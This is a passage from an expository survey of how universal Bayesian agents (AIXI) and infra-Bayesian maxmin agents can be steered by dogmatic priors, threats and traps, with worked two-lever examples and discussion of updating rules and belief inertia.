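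The indifference prior leaves AIXI with no preferences when the agent has a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. With two actions, 0 and 1, the machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask and flips the agent's action wherever the mask has a 1. All masks are equally likely, so the agent's choices have no effect on what it expects to observe. Every policy is therefore optimal, and only the tie-breaking rule determines what the agent does. Leike's thesis adds a third bad prior, aimed at AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that runs only programs whose estimates of their own value it can verify by proof. On a suitably chosen machine, AIXItl can't verify any programs, so it has none to run.

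### How contrived is the prior?

The obvious objection is that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural, and they offer their results as a guide in the search for a natural one. The theorem shows that universality alone guarantees very little about behaviour, but it does not show that a typical universal prior is dogmatic.

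A preference for simple environments does not exclude the dogmatic prior, because simplicity depends on the machine used to measure it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that one can choose the machine so that the standard simplicity prior is dogmatic.

One could instead require the chosen machine to be close to some ordinary reference machine, so that each can run the other's programs after a short translator. The dogmatic machine does surprisingly well on this test, since it can run ordinary programs after a translator of only $\lceil-\log_2\varepsilon\rceil$ bits, which is 4 bits for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 10 bits for $\varepsilon=0.001$. The translator in the other direction is at most as long as the complexity of the reference machine plus that of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, up to a constant. The test would therefore exclude dogmas that take long to describe, but not "always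 pull lever A". Someone would also still have to choose the reference machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid this choice by looking for a stable distribution over machines that simulate one another, and found that none exists.

There is still a reason to expect less trouble from an ordinary machine. Changing a single constant turns a program that punishes departures from $\pi$ with reward 0 into one that rewards them with 1. On a machine that treats the two constants alike, the two environments have nearly the same weight, so the possible loss and gain from departing roughly offset each other. The dogmatic machine breaks this symmetry. But this argument is informal, and no theorem shows that a reasonable machine must treat the constants alike.

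Even an ideal machine would leave part of the problem, because Laurent Orseau proved a result, restated by Leike, that holds for every prior with positive weight on all computable environments. Consider a world in which a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while exploring loses the agent nearly all the reward it cares about and then returns it to where it started. A Bayesian agent explores this world only finitely often. If it explored forever, it would learn to expect almost no reward whenever it explored. But it always gives this world some weight, so it would always know of a policy with a clearly higher expected value and would choose that instead. After some step, it therefore never explores again. Now consider a second world that is identical up to that step, but in which exploring gives a reward of 1 from then on. The agent never discovers this reward, and loses half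 the available value at every later step.

Orseau called this the "good enough effect". It can occur even if the reference machine is ordinary and the agent expects no punishment. It is also a milder failure than the one a dogmatic prior causes. The agent settles on a policy it has some reason to like and does badly in certain unlucky worlds, whereas a dogmatic prior lets the designer dictate the policy in advance.

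### Smaller classes and shorter punishments

The 2015 proof relies on AIXI's list of hypotheses containing an environment that copies the agent's own mixture. Most lists contain no such environment. Leike showed in his thesis that the theorem does not need one, at least for deterministic policies.

His version gives each environment $\mu_i$ a punishing twin $\rho_i$, which behaves like $\mu_i$ until the agent departs from $\pi$ and then gives a reward of 0 forever. The twins share a total prior weight of $1-\varepsilon$ in the same proportions as the old prior, and the original environments share the remaining $\varepsilon$. Each environment behaves identically to its twin as long as the agent follows $\pi$, so evidence gathered under $\pi$ can move weight from one environment to another but never from a twin to its original. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent may learn the laws of its world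 perfectly and still assign a probability of at least 0.9 to being punished the first time it departs from $\pi$.

The danger arises only if the agent's list contains the punishing twins and someone is free to choose the weights. An agent that considers only levers with fixed rates of reward avoids it, because its list contains no such twins.

The punishment does not have to be permanent. Leike notes that a similar prior can trap the agent even in a class of worlds where it can always recover, provided that its patience is bounded. Suppose that pulling lever B might stop all rewards for 500 days, after which lever A works again. With rewards of 0.5 for A and 0.8 for a safe B, the agent avoided B if it gave a permanent punishment a probability above 0.375. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 500 days away is worth only 0.0066 of one today, so the threshold for the temporary punishment is almost the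 same, at about 0.377. With $\gamma=0.9999$, the threshold rises to about 0.92, so the agent would avoid B only if it thought the punishment very likely.

### Recent work on universal agents

Leike concluded that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", dependent on the choice of prior, and not universally optimal as Hutter had conjectured. Later work largely accepts this, and some of it changes how the agent explores. For instance, Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe a universal agent that acts at random in a small, fixed fraction of steps. They prove that under a grain-of-truth condition, its value ends up within any chosen distance of the best possible value.

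The problem extends to groups of agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* studies agents that treat their own actions as part of the world they predict. It proves that for any true environment with several agents, and any deterministic policies for them, there are beliefs under which each agent's policy is the best response and nothing the agents see contradicts what they believe. The same is true of ordinary Bayesian agents that regard themselves as separate from their environment. This too is an existence result, so it leaves open how often agents would hold such beliefs. But it does mean that stable behaviour and accurate predictions are not enough to show that the agents are doing well.

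Agents that predict themselves may be even easier to trap. An ordinary agent avoids lever B only if it thinks that pulling B causes the punishment. A self-predicting agent can also treat its own action as evidence about which world it is in. If it believed that agents like itself pull B only in worlds where rewards are poor anyway, it would avoid B even if pulling it had no effect on rewards, and it would never find out that the belief was wrong. The paper leaves open how such agents could explore enough to correct these beliefs without running into real disasters.

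Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use the same mechanism to make an agent reluctant to try new strategies, which may be harmful in ways its designers did not foresee. They accept that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or walks into them. They make the possible punishment more severe instead of giving a punishing hypothesis more weight. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as some large negative number $-L$.

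Suppose $L=99$ and an agent reliably earns 0.9 per step. It considers a new plan that would pay 1 per step forever, except for a probability $q$ that it leads to $-99$ per step forever. The plan is worth $1-100q$ per step on average, so the agent rejects it unless $q$ is below 0.001. If the worst possible reward were 0, the plan would be worth $1-q$, and the agent would accept it for any $q$ below 0.1. When the possible loss is a hundred times larger, a hundredth of the probability is therefore enough to deter the agent. Such an agent would hardly ever discover anything for itself, so Ebtekar and Cohen have trusted mentors take over from time to time and explore.

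## The same threat under maxmin and infra-Bayesian rules

A dogmatic prior traps a Bayesian agent by giving a punishing hypothesis a large weight. The Knightian mixture has no weights to set badly, but without them the agent cannot discount far-fetched threats. The prior mixture, which infra-Bayesians normally use, puts weights on laws, and most of the Bayesian argument carries over to it.

### One threat in an unweighted set

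In the two-lever example, lever A gives a reward of 0.5 a day. Lever B gives 0.8 under the ordinary hypothesis, but under the punishing hypothesis the first pull of B ends all rewards. A maxmin agent that holds both hypotheses without weights looks only at the lower of a policy's two values. With $\gamma=0.99$, they are:

| Policy | Ordinary | Punishing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
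| Always pull B | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull A for 100 days, then B | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Waiting before pulling B, or leaving the choice to chance, reduces the possible loss but does not remove it. For example, an agent that pulls B on the first day with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays with A forever, has a worst case of 0.45. Only a policy that never pulls B has a worst case of 0.5.

This calculation doesn't use the probability of the punishing hypothesis. A Bayesian agent that gave the hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance of being true would pull B and expect almost 0.8. The maxmin agent pulls A as long as the hypothesis is in its set. The size of the possible gain doesn't matter either. If A gave 0.001 a day and B gave 1, the maxmin agent would still choose A, because 0.001 is more than 0.

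The same construction works for any policy $\pi$ and any set of environments. Add to the set a punishing twin of each environment, as in Leike's version of the dogmatic prior. The twins leave the worst case of $\pi$ unchanged, since an agent that follows $\pi$ never triggers the punishment. Now let $\mu$ be the environment in which $\pi$ does worst, $\mu'$ its twin, and $\sigma$ any other policy. In $\mu'$, $\sigma$ earns what $\pi$ earns until the two part, and nothing afterwards. Therefore

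$$V_{\text{Knight}}(\sigma)\le V(\sigma,\mu')\le V(\pi,\mu)=V_{\text{Knight}}(\pi).$$

Other policies can at most tie with $\pi$ in the worst case, even if its worst-case value is zero. With the dogmatic prior of *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, however, the agent may abandon $\pi$ once it expects too little value from it.

An experiment by Aryal and colleagues gives an idea of how much reward an agent loses through this caution. One of two arms gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the first arm also had a small chance of giving −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no weights to the safe and risky families of worlds. When 99% of worlds were risky, its median total regret was 9.6. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did equally well, while one that believed only 1% of worlds were risky had a median regret of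 609.6.

When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds an average of 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution did prevent some disasters. Its catastrophe rate was zero, compared with 1.5% for the Bayesian agent.

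The reported regrets imply that each pull of a trapped arm had a 1% chance of disaster, or an expected loss of 10. If $\alpha$ is the probability that the world is risky, a Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives more reward values that arm at $0.7-10\alpha$ per pull, and avoids it only if $\alpha$ is above 0.04. The infra-Bayesian agent would avoid it just as strongly even if only one world in a billion were risky.

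### Opposite threats and the set of everything

Suppose the set also contains, from the start, a hypothesis under which B gives 0.8 until the agent first pulls A, and from that day on both levers give 0. Always pulling A and always pulling B now both have a worst case of 0. The agent kept to A when the only threat was against pulling B, but it now has no reason to prefer either lever.

Choosing the lever by a secret coin toss can help. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) notes that the maxmin rule often allows random decisions. Suppose the agent commits to A with probability $q$ and to B otherwise. Its value is $0.5q$ if B is the punished lever and $0.8(1-q)$ if A is. These are equal at $q=8/13$, which guarantees the agent about 0.31.

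This works only if Murphy knows the probabilities but not the result of the toss. Infra-Bayesians often treat the agent's source of randomness as part of the environment, so a hypothesis can allow for a coin that is biased or that an adversary can read. If the set contains hypotheses in which the coin always picks the punished lever, the worst case is 0 again.

If the set contains every environment, one of them gives a reward of 0 whatever the agent does. Every policy therefore has a worst case of 0, and the maxmin rule ranks all policies equally. The tie-breaking rule alone determines what the agent does, as with AIXI under the indifference prior.

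Removing the hopeless environment would hardly help, because environments that work like combination locks cause nearly the same problem. In each of them, the agent gets nothing for the first twenty days. After that, it gets 1 a day forever if its first twenty pulls matched a certain sequence of A's and B's, and 0 a day if they didn't. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that enters the right code has a value of 0.82. But there are about a million possible codes, so any policy, even a random one, has a value below one in a million for some code. Longer codes bring the worst-case value arbitrarily close to 0.

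A maxmin agent therefore needs a set that excludes some hypotheses, and its behaviour depends heavily on which ones its designers exclude. If they exclude the punishing hypothesis about B, the agent pulls B. If they include it, the agent pulls A, and if they also include its opposite, the agent is indifferent between A and B. None of these choices depends on how likely anyone thinks the hypotheses are.

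One compromise uses weights to decide which hypotheses count and takes the worst case over those. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) defines an agent that ranks its hypotheses about the world by their current probability, takes them from the top until they cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, and maximises the worst-case expected reward among them. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent ignores the threat from lever B if the punishing hypothesis has probability 0.04 and the ordinary one has 0.96. If the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.94, it needs both hypotheses to cover 95% of its belief, so it avoids B, just as it would if the hypotheses had no weights.

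This cut-off depends on how the agent divides up its other hypotheses. Suppose the ordinary hypothesis is split into 96 variants with slightly different rewards for B, each with probability 0.01. A punishing hypothesis with probability 0.04 is then the most probable model, so the agent always includes it. The total probability of punishment is the same as before, but now the agent avoids B.

### Hypotheses that drop out

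A hopeless hypothesis has a very different effect in a prior mixture. Suppose a law with weight $h$ gives every policy the same worst-case value $c$. The value of a policy is then

$$V_{\text{prior}}(\pi)=h\,c+\sum_{\text{other laws}}w_i\,\underline{V}_i(\pi).$$

The term $hc$ is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, and the agent chooses as if the law were not on its list.

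In the usual illustration, an agent gives a probability of 95% to the levers behaving normally and 5% to a law under which anything could happen, including a meteor strike that kills it. Murphy would always choose the meteor, so every policy has a value of 0 under this law. Lever A is then worth $0.95\times0.5=0.475$ and lever B is worth $0.95\times0.8=0.76$, so the agent pulls B, as it would without the meteor. If the meteor instead brought bliss to everyone whatever the agent did, both values would rise by 0.05 and the agent would still pull B.

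The weight of the hopeless law doesn't affect the agent's choice. At a weight of 99.9%, the values of A and B would shrink to 0.0005 and 0.0008, and the agent would still pull B. In a Knightian mixture, the same law would instead reduce both values to 0 and leave the agent indifferent.

A law can drop out even if it doesn't mention disaster. If a law requires only that the next position on a chessboard be legal, Murphy may be able to checkmate the agent whatever it plays. A law that lets Murphy bias every coin toss separately is equally useless to an agent that has to predict each toss, since any way of guessing could be wrong every time.

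Cancellation is complete only if the law gives every policy the same value. Even with a meteor on the way, some acts might be worth something, such as saying goodbye to one's family. Suppose a day's work is worth 0.8 without a meteor and 0 with one, while a day of goodbyes is worth 0.3 without a meteor and 0.1 with one. In a Knightian mixture, the worst case is 0 for work and 0.1 for goodbyes, so the agent chooses goodbyes. In a prior mixture with a 5% weight on the meteor, work is worth 0.76 and goodbyes 0.29, so the agent works.

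The possibility of a meteor can still influence small decisions under the prior mixture. If phoning one's parents before work lowers the day's value from 0.8 to 0.798 without a meteor and raises it from 0 to 0.05 with one, the weighted total rises from 0.76 to 0.7606, so the agent makes the call. With these weights, a precaution is worth taking only if it adds more than nineteen times as much value in the meteor case as it removes in the normal one.

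The punishing hypothesis about lever B does not cancel, because it gives 0.5 to always pulling A and 0 to always pulling B. Any law that lowers the value of some policies but not others affects the agent's choice in proportion to the law's weight.

### Rival threats

An agent's list might contain many threats, each requiring different actions. Alex Appel argued informally, in an online discussion of the theory, that among hypotheses of the form "do this sequence of actions or suffer disaster", the agent obeys the one with the most weight. Suppose law $i$ has weight $w_i$ and gives a value of 1 to an agent that performs the sequence $s_i$ and 0 to any other. If no policy can perform two of the sequences, performing $s_i$ is worth $w_i$, so the agent performs the sequence whose law has the largest weight.

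The choice can therefore depend on a small difference in weights. With weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the agent obeys the first law. If a designer moved 0.02 from the first law to the second, the agent would obey the second. Appel compared this sensitivity to AIXI's, and the comparison is exact in this example because each law describes a single environment, so the worst-case value under a law is just the value in that environment.

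The rule that the heaviest threat wins holds only when the laws have equal stakes and incompatible demands. If one policy could satisfy both of the laws with weight 0.33, it would be worth 0.66 and would beat obeying the law with weight 0.34. A law that threatens only a tenth of the agent's reward has a tenth of the influence of an equally weighted law that threatens all of it. When the list includes ordinary hypotheses, the agent also counts the reward it would lose by obeying if they were true.

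Opposite threats partly offset each other in a prior mixture. Let $p$ be the weight of the law that punishes B and $m$ the weight of the opposite law, under which B gives 0.8 until the agent pulls A. Always pulling A earns 0.5 under every law except the opposite one, so its value is $0.5(1-m)$. Always pulling B earns 0.8 under every law except the punishing one, so its value is $0.8(1-p)$. If the two threats have equal weight, the agent pulls B, as it would with no threats at all. If $m=0.2$, the agent keeps pulling A only when $p$ is above 0.5, compared with 0.375 when $m=0$.

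A threat or promise can also gain weight during the agent's life. In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, Matolcsi imagines a Bayesian agent whose observations start to spell out a message in Morse code. The message promises a long run of rewards if the agent keeps taking a costly action until a certain turn. The agent complies but gets no reward, and then receives a new message with an apology and another promise.

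If the agent's prior gives enough weight to hypotheses in which such messages are true, and its other hypotheses make the messages very unlikely, the agent can keep complying for a substantial fraction of its expected lifetime. None of these hypotheses involves permanent harm. Matolcsi thinks this failure is less likely under a prior that favours simplicity, because a hypothesis that rewards disobedience should get about as much weight as one that rewards obedience. As with the two levers, the agent is safe from a threat or promise only if its prior gives comparable weight to the opposite one.

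### A dogmatic prior over laws

If every law on an agent's list is an ordinary environment, Murphy has nothing to choose and the prior mixture is a Bayesian average. Aryal and colleagues checked this in four two-armed bandits, where their infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the same hypotheses behaved identically. An infra-Bayesian agent whose list consists of all computable environments is therefore AIXI, and a dogmatic prior can determine its behaviour in the same way.

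AIXI can be understood as a pessimistic agent. Some programs on its list stop producing output, so the probabilities of its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. The missing probability is usually interpreted as a chance of death, with no reward afterwards. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) treat it as ignorance instead in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They use a credal set containing every way of distributing the missing probability, and show that the worst-case value over this set equals AIXI's standard value if the lowest possible reward is 0.

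For example, suppose AIXI's mixture assigns a probability of 0.7 to a future with a reward of 1 at every step and 0.1 to one with a reward of 0.5 at every step, and leaves 0.2 unassigned. Murphy assigns the missing 0.2 to a future without rewards. The value is $0.7+0.05=0.75$, the same as if the agent had a 20% chance of dying at once. The theorem about dogmatic priors concerns this same value, so it already covers one pessimistic agent, though that agent is pessimistic only about the missing probability.

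The two interpretations can lead to different choices if the lowest reward is above 0. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Always taking the safe action is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, the risky policy is worth 4/3, because the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every step, the lowest the environment gives. The lowest reward therefore limits how strongly Murphy can deter the agent.

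No published theorem appears to extend the dogmatic prior to laws in general, but a counterpart follows from the definitions. For any prior mixture, let $V_0(\sigma)$ be the worst-case value it gives to a policy $\sigma$. Choose a policy $\pi$ and let $v=V_0(\pi)$. Add a law with weight $p$ that allows exactly what the old mixture allows as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 forever after any departure. Multiply the old weights by $1-p$.

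Under the new law, $\pi$ has the same worst case as before. Its total value is therefore

$$p\,v+(1-p)\,v=v.$$

A policy $\sigma$ that departs at the first step gets nothing under the new law, so its value is

$$p\cdot 0+(1-p)\,V_0(\sigma)\le 1-p.$$

If $p$ is greater than $1-v$, keeping to $\pi$ is better than any departure at the first step. The same condition holds for a Bayesian agent. For example, if $\pi$ is worth 0.6, a weight of 0.45 is enough, because departing is then worth at most 0.55.

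Departures at later steps need more care, because Murphy may choose a world in which the agent never reaches the history in question. Let $\mu$ be the worst case for $\pi$ under the old mixture. Suppose that in $\mu$ an agent following $\pi$ reaches a history $h$ after $t$ steps with probability $q$, and that $\pi$ has a value of $c$ from there onwards. A policy $\sigma$ that departs from $\pi$ only at $h$ loses at least $q\gamma^t c$ under the new law, and gains at most $q\gamma^t(1-c)$ under the old mixture. Weighting these by $p$ and $1-p$ shows that $\pi$ is better than $\sigma$ by at least

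$$q\,\gamma^t\,(p+c-1).$$

If $q$ is positive and $p$ is greater than $1-c$, the agent strictly prefers to keep to $\pi$. If $h$ has zero probability in Murphy's worst case, then $q=0$ and the bound is 0, so departing at $h$ cannot improve on $\pi$ but may do equally well.

Suppose lever A pays either 0.5 every day or 0.9 every day, and the law lets Murphy choose which. Lever B pays 1, but a new law with weight 0.6 punishes any pull of B. In the worst case for always pulling A, A pays 0.5, so a record of days with 0.9 has probability 0. The agent considers a plan to switch to B if A pays 0.9 for the first ten days. Under the new law, Murphy would let A pay 0.9 for those ten days and then punish the switch, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the plan would be worth only 0.086. Its total value is $0.6\times0.086+0.4\times0.5$, or about 0.25. The agent rejects it because always pulling A is worth 0.5.

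If the agent plans to switch to B after 81 good days, the rewards it collects before switching are already worth 0.501. Murphy can do more harm by making A pay 0.5 throughout, so the plan is worth 0.5, the same as always pulling A. The agent is therefore indifferent between trying B after 81 good days and staying with A. If the threat is false, switching would raise its reward from 0.9 to 1, but this gain does not affect the maxmin value because it does not occur in the worst case.

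### What pessimism adds

Up to this point, the prior mixture has needed the same weight on a punishing hypothesis as a Bayesian average would. The thresholds differ once the ordinary hypothesis is imprecise. Suppose A still pays exactly 0.5 but the ordinary law says only that B pays between 0.6 and 1. Murphy picks 0.6, so the agent pulls B only if

$$0.6(1-p)>0.5,\quad\text{that is, if } p<\tfrac16\approx0.167.$$

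A Bayesian agent that used the midpoint of the range, 0.8, would pull B for any $p$ below 0.375. At $p=0.25$, it values B at 0.6 and pulls it, while the infra-Bayesian agent values B at 0.45 and stays with A. If the range for B reached down to 0.5, any positive weight on the punishing hypothesis would deter the infra-Bayesian agent.

Imprecision about A has the opposite effect. If A yields between 0.3 and 0.7 while B yields exactly 0.8, A is worth 0.3 in the worst case, and the agent still chooses B for any $p$ below 0.625. A pessimistic agent favours whichever lever has the narrower range. This will often be the lever it has pulled many times, since it usually knows more about that one.

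Suppose the agent can say only that the punishing hypothesis has a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. Murphy then picks 0.5, B is worth $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, and the agent pulls A. The agent prefers A exactly when the top of the range is above 0.375. The Knightian mixture is the extreme case in which the range runs from 0 to 1.

A law can also act as a threat without describing any punishment. For example, a law might guarantee a reward of 0.5 from lever A as long as the agent has pulled only A, and leave everything else unspecified. Murphy can then set the reward to 0 forever after the first pull of B. Under this law, always pulling A is therefore worth 0.5 and always pulling B is worth 0, just as under the punishing hypothesis. If the law has a weight of 0.4 and the ordinary hypothesis has 0.6, B is worth 0.48 overall and the agent never tries it.

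A Bayesian agent would normally treat the same ignorance differently. If it thought B equally likely to pay anything from 0 to 1 under the law that leaves B's payoff open, it would expect 0.5 from B under that law and 0.8 under the ordinary hypothesis. Weighting these by 0.4 and 0.6, it would value B at 0.68 and pull it.

This weakens the informal argument that, on a reasonable machine, programs that reward departures from a policy should roughly offset those that punish them. A law that leaves departures unspecified has no offsetting counterpart, because Murphy always fills its gaps in the worst way. It is also shorter to state than a law that adds a clause about B, so a prior that favours simplicity may give it more weight. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are attractive mainly because they can leave part of a world undescribed, but this also makes them discourage acts they do not describe.

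### The unknown and the unknowable

A critic objected to worst-case reasoning on the grounds that a person might, in the worst case, have a stroke in the next few seconds, and nobody chooses policies by how they do in that case. Kosoy replied that an infra-Bayesian agent does not do so either, because it has a prior over many laws. One of these laws might cap the chance of a stroke, and the agent could learn it and plan accordingly. The agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable".

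The reply works well for strokes. A law that sets no limit on the chance of a stroke lets Murphy cause one immediately whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the choice of policy. Under a law that limits the chance to one in ten thousand a day, policies can still differ in value, and the agent can plan as if the chance were exactly that high. Laws that predict frequent strokes lose weight as days pass without one.

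Neither part of this answer covers the hypothesis that pulling lever B is punished. That hypothesis does not drop out, because it predicts different outcomes for the two levers, and it loses no weight while the agent keeps pulling A. Yet the agent could find out whether it is true by pulling B once.

Strictly speaking, Kosoy's claim holds when the threat is a separate law. Murphy then does not choose whether the punishing law is true, and the agent gives that law weight $p$ instead of assuming it. With $p=0.3$ and a precise ordinary hypothesis, the agent pulls B and learns whether the punishing law is true. With $p=0.4$ it stays with A, as a Bayesian agent would, so worst-case reasoning does not cause this failure.

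The claim is less accurate when a law simply doesn't specify B's reward. Within that law, the agent assumes Murphy will pick the worst reward, even though it could find out the actual one. Other laws on its list may describe B, but they count only in proportion to their weight. Whether the agent tries B therefore depends on how much of the prior goes to laws that guarantee a good result from B.

In an exchange about pessimistic agents, Kosoy called infra-Bayesianism roughly orthogonal to the problem of traps, because it is meant to handle environments that the agent cannot fully describe. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* also treats traps as a separate, open question. It concludes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian learning theory has a good account of how an agent should act when its environment might contain traps.

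## Why evidence does not settle the matter

An agent can keep pulling lever A indefinitely without losing its fear of lever B, because the results from lever A fit the ordinary and the punishing hypothesis equally well. Only results from lever B would distinguish the two, and a pessimist is less willing than a Bayesian to pull it.

### Three ways to update a set

A Bayesian agent has a single distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule. An agent with a set of distributions must also decide whether an observation should remove any of them. The simplest approach is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately and keep them all. If the agent's probability for the punishing hypothesis ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, the range is the same after a thousand days with lever A, because the observations are equally likely whether or not the hypothesis is true.

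Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule that can remove theories from the agent's set. After each observation, the agent calculates how probable each theory made the whole record. It discards any theory that made the record less than $\alpha$ times as probable as the best theory did, and applies Bayes' rule to the rest. With $\alpha$ near 0 it discards almost nothing, and with $\alpha=1$ it keeps only the theories that fit best. The agent repeats the test on the longer record each time, so a discarded theory can return.

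This rule doesn't remove the punishing hypothesis either. Both hypotheses assign probability 1 to the record from lever A, so they tie for the best fit and the rule keeps both, even with $\alpha=1$.

The infra-Bayesian rule works on pairs $(\lambda\mu,b)$ of a distribution $\mu$ with its scale factor $\lambda$ and an added constant $b$. Each pair values a policy at $\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[U]+b$. Let $L$ be 1 for histories that agree with the latest observation and 0 for all others. In the form that Aryal and colleagues use, the agent replaces each pair as follows:

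$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\bigl(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,U]\bigr)$$

Unlike Bayes' rule, this doesn't scale up the weights of the remaining histories. The agent then rescales all the pairs in the same way, which doesn't affect its choices.

This rule changes nothing when applied to the record from lever A. No other record was possible under either hypothesis, so the rule drops no histories and the constants stay at 0. If a fair coin decided each of A's rewards, every toss would halve the scale factor in both pairs and add the same amount to both constants, and the comparison between the levers would have the same result.

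### Evidence that a pessimist ignores

The three rules give different results once the evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses. The warning light described earlier flashes on 1% of days with lever A under the punishing hypothesis and never under the ordinary one. Suppose an agent holds the two hypotheses without weights and has seen 230 days without a flash. Under the punishing hypothesis, the probability of that record is $0.99^{230}$, or about 0.099.

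With $\alpha=0.1$, Epstein and Schneider's rule now discards the punishing hypothesis, and the agent pulls B. An agent that updates member by member keeps both hypotheses in its set, so its worst case for B is still 0 and it stays with A.

The infra-Bayesian agent also stays with A. In its pair for the punishing hypothesis, the scale factor has fallen to 0.099. The constant has risen to about 0.45, because the agent would have gone on earning 0.5 a day from lever A if the light had flashed. Counting only rewards still to come, the values are:

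| | Ordinary | Punishing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with A | 0.80 or less, here 0.50 | $0.099\times0.5+0.45=0.50$ | 0.50 |
| Switch to B | 0.80 | $0.099\times0+0.45=0.45$ | 0.45 |

As more days pass without a flash, the worst case for switching rises towards 0.5 but never reaches it. The constant keeps the original plan ranked best, so an infra-Bayesian agent changes its behaviour in response to evidence only if that plan provided for the change. A plan to switch after enough days without a flash has a slightly lower worst case than a plan never to switch.

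The result changes if the agent puts prior weights on the two hypotheses. If both weights start at 0.5, the weight of the punishing hypothesis falls to 0.09 after 230 dark days, and with $\gamma=0.99$ the agent pulls B.

The statistician Leonard Savage objected to worst-case reasoning on these grounds long before infra-Bayesianism. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954) describes a man who is about to use a ladder when it occurs to him that it may be defective. If he replaces it, he loses 1 unit of utility. If he uses it, he loses 10 units if it is defective and gains 1 if it is sound. The maxmin rule recommends replacing the ladder, since the worst case is then −1 instead of −10.

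Suppose he can now test the ladder for free, and the test passes every sound ladder but only one defective ladder in a thousand. If he uses the ladder whenever it passes, his expected result with a defective ladder is $0.999\times(-1)+0.001\times(-10)=-1.009$. That is worse than the −1 he gets by discarding it, so he discards the ladder even after it passes. He gives up 2 units if the ladder is sound to avoid an expected loss of 0.009 if it is defective. As Savage put it, he will discard the ladder "no matter what tests tend to show that it is sound".

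Savage's remedy was to minimise the largest regret. Discarding the ladder regardless has a regret of 2 if it is sound, while relying on the test has a regret of at most 0.009, so the man relies on the test. Against this remedy, Giovanni Parmigiani showed in 1992 that an agent minimising regret will also refuse to pay anything for some relevant experiments. Sadler (2015) replies in *Minimax and the value of information* that there is always some experiment that such an agent would pay for, whereas in some problems no experiment has any value to a maxmin agent. Even a Bayesian would never pay for certain relevant experiments.

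The regret rule changes the decision about the two levers. Never pulling B has a regret of 0.3 if the ordinary hypothesis is true, and pulling B has a regret of 0.5 if the punishing hypothesis is true. An agent that commits to B with probability 3/8 and to A otherwise has an expected regret of 0.1875 under either hypothesis, which is the lowest maximum it can achieve. A thousand earlier days with lever A would not change any of these numbers, so the data still would not affect the decision.

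### Ignorance that wears off

Ordinary ignorance about a coin behaves quite differently, at least for an agent with a suitable set of priors. A beta prior is a standard distribution over the coin's unknown bias. It has a starting forecast $t$, the initial probability of heads, and a strength $s$, which measures how much data it takes to move that forecast. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

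$$\frac{s\,t+h}{s+n}.$$

The statistician Peter Walley proposed using all the beta priors of one fixed strength at once. With strength $s=2$, their forecasts for the probability of heads range from 0 to 1 before any tosses. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, they range from 0.58 to 0.75 (7/12 to 9/12). After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, they range from 0.699 to 0.701, so little remains of the agent's initial ignorance about the coin.

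A set containing beta priors of every strength never converges on a single forecast. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the prior with strength 790 and a starting forecast of 1/790 gives a forecast of 0.01, while the prior with strength 390 and a starting forecast of 389/390 gives 0.99. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, those two forecasts have moved toward 0.7, but stronger priors in the set now give 0.01 and 0.99. The range of forecasts runs from 0 to 1 however long the agent watches, although the forecast from each individual prior would eventually converge on the right answer.

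Epstein and Schneider's rule can solve this problem. If a set has one member for each possible bias of a coin, updating member by member keeps them all. Under the rule, again with $\alpha=0.1$, the agent keeps only biases between about 0.37 and 0.93 after 7 heads in 10 tosses, and only those between about 0.67 and 0.73 after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses.

Even with the likelihood test, some ignorance remains if the source of the data keeps changing. Epstein and Schneider describe a sequence of urns with five balls each, black or white. One coin toss at the start fixes the colour of one ball in every urn. A new administrator picks the other four for each urn and must include at least one of each colour. If 60% of the balls drawn are black, the fixed ball may be black and half of the others black on average, or the fixed ball may be white and every administrator may have chosen three black ones.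 An agent using the test eventually rejects the second explanation as too great a coincidence, whereas without the test it would take both seriously forever. The agent then becomes confident that the fixed ball is black, but it never learns what the next administrator will do.

### The debate about belief inertia

Philosophers call the failure to learn from coin tosses belief inertia. Walley discussed it in 1991, and it became a central objection to a view defended by the philosopher James Joyce. Joyce holds that someone with little evidence should keep every probability function compatible with what they know, because settling on a precise probability would go beyond the evidence. For a coin of completely unknown bias, this seems to mean keeping all of them, including those that many tosses would barely change.

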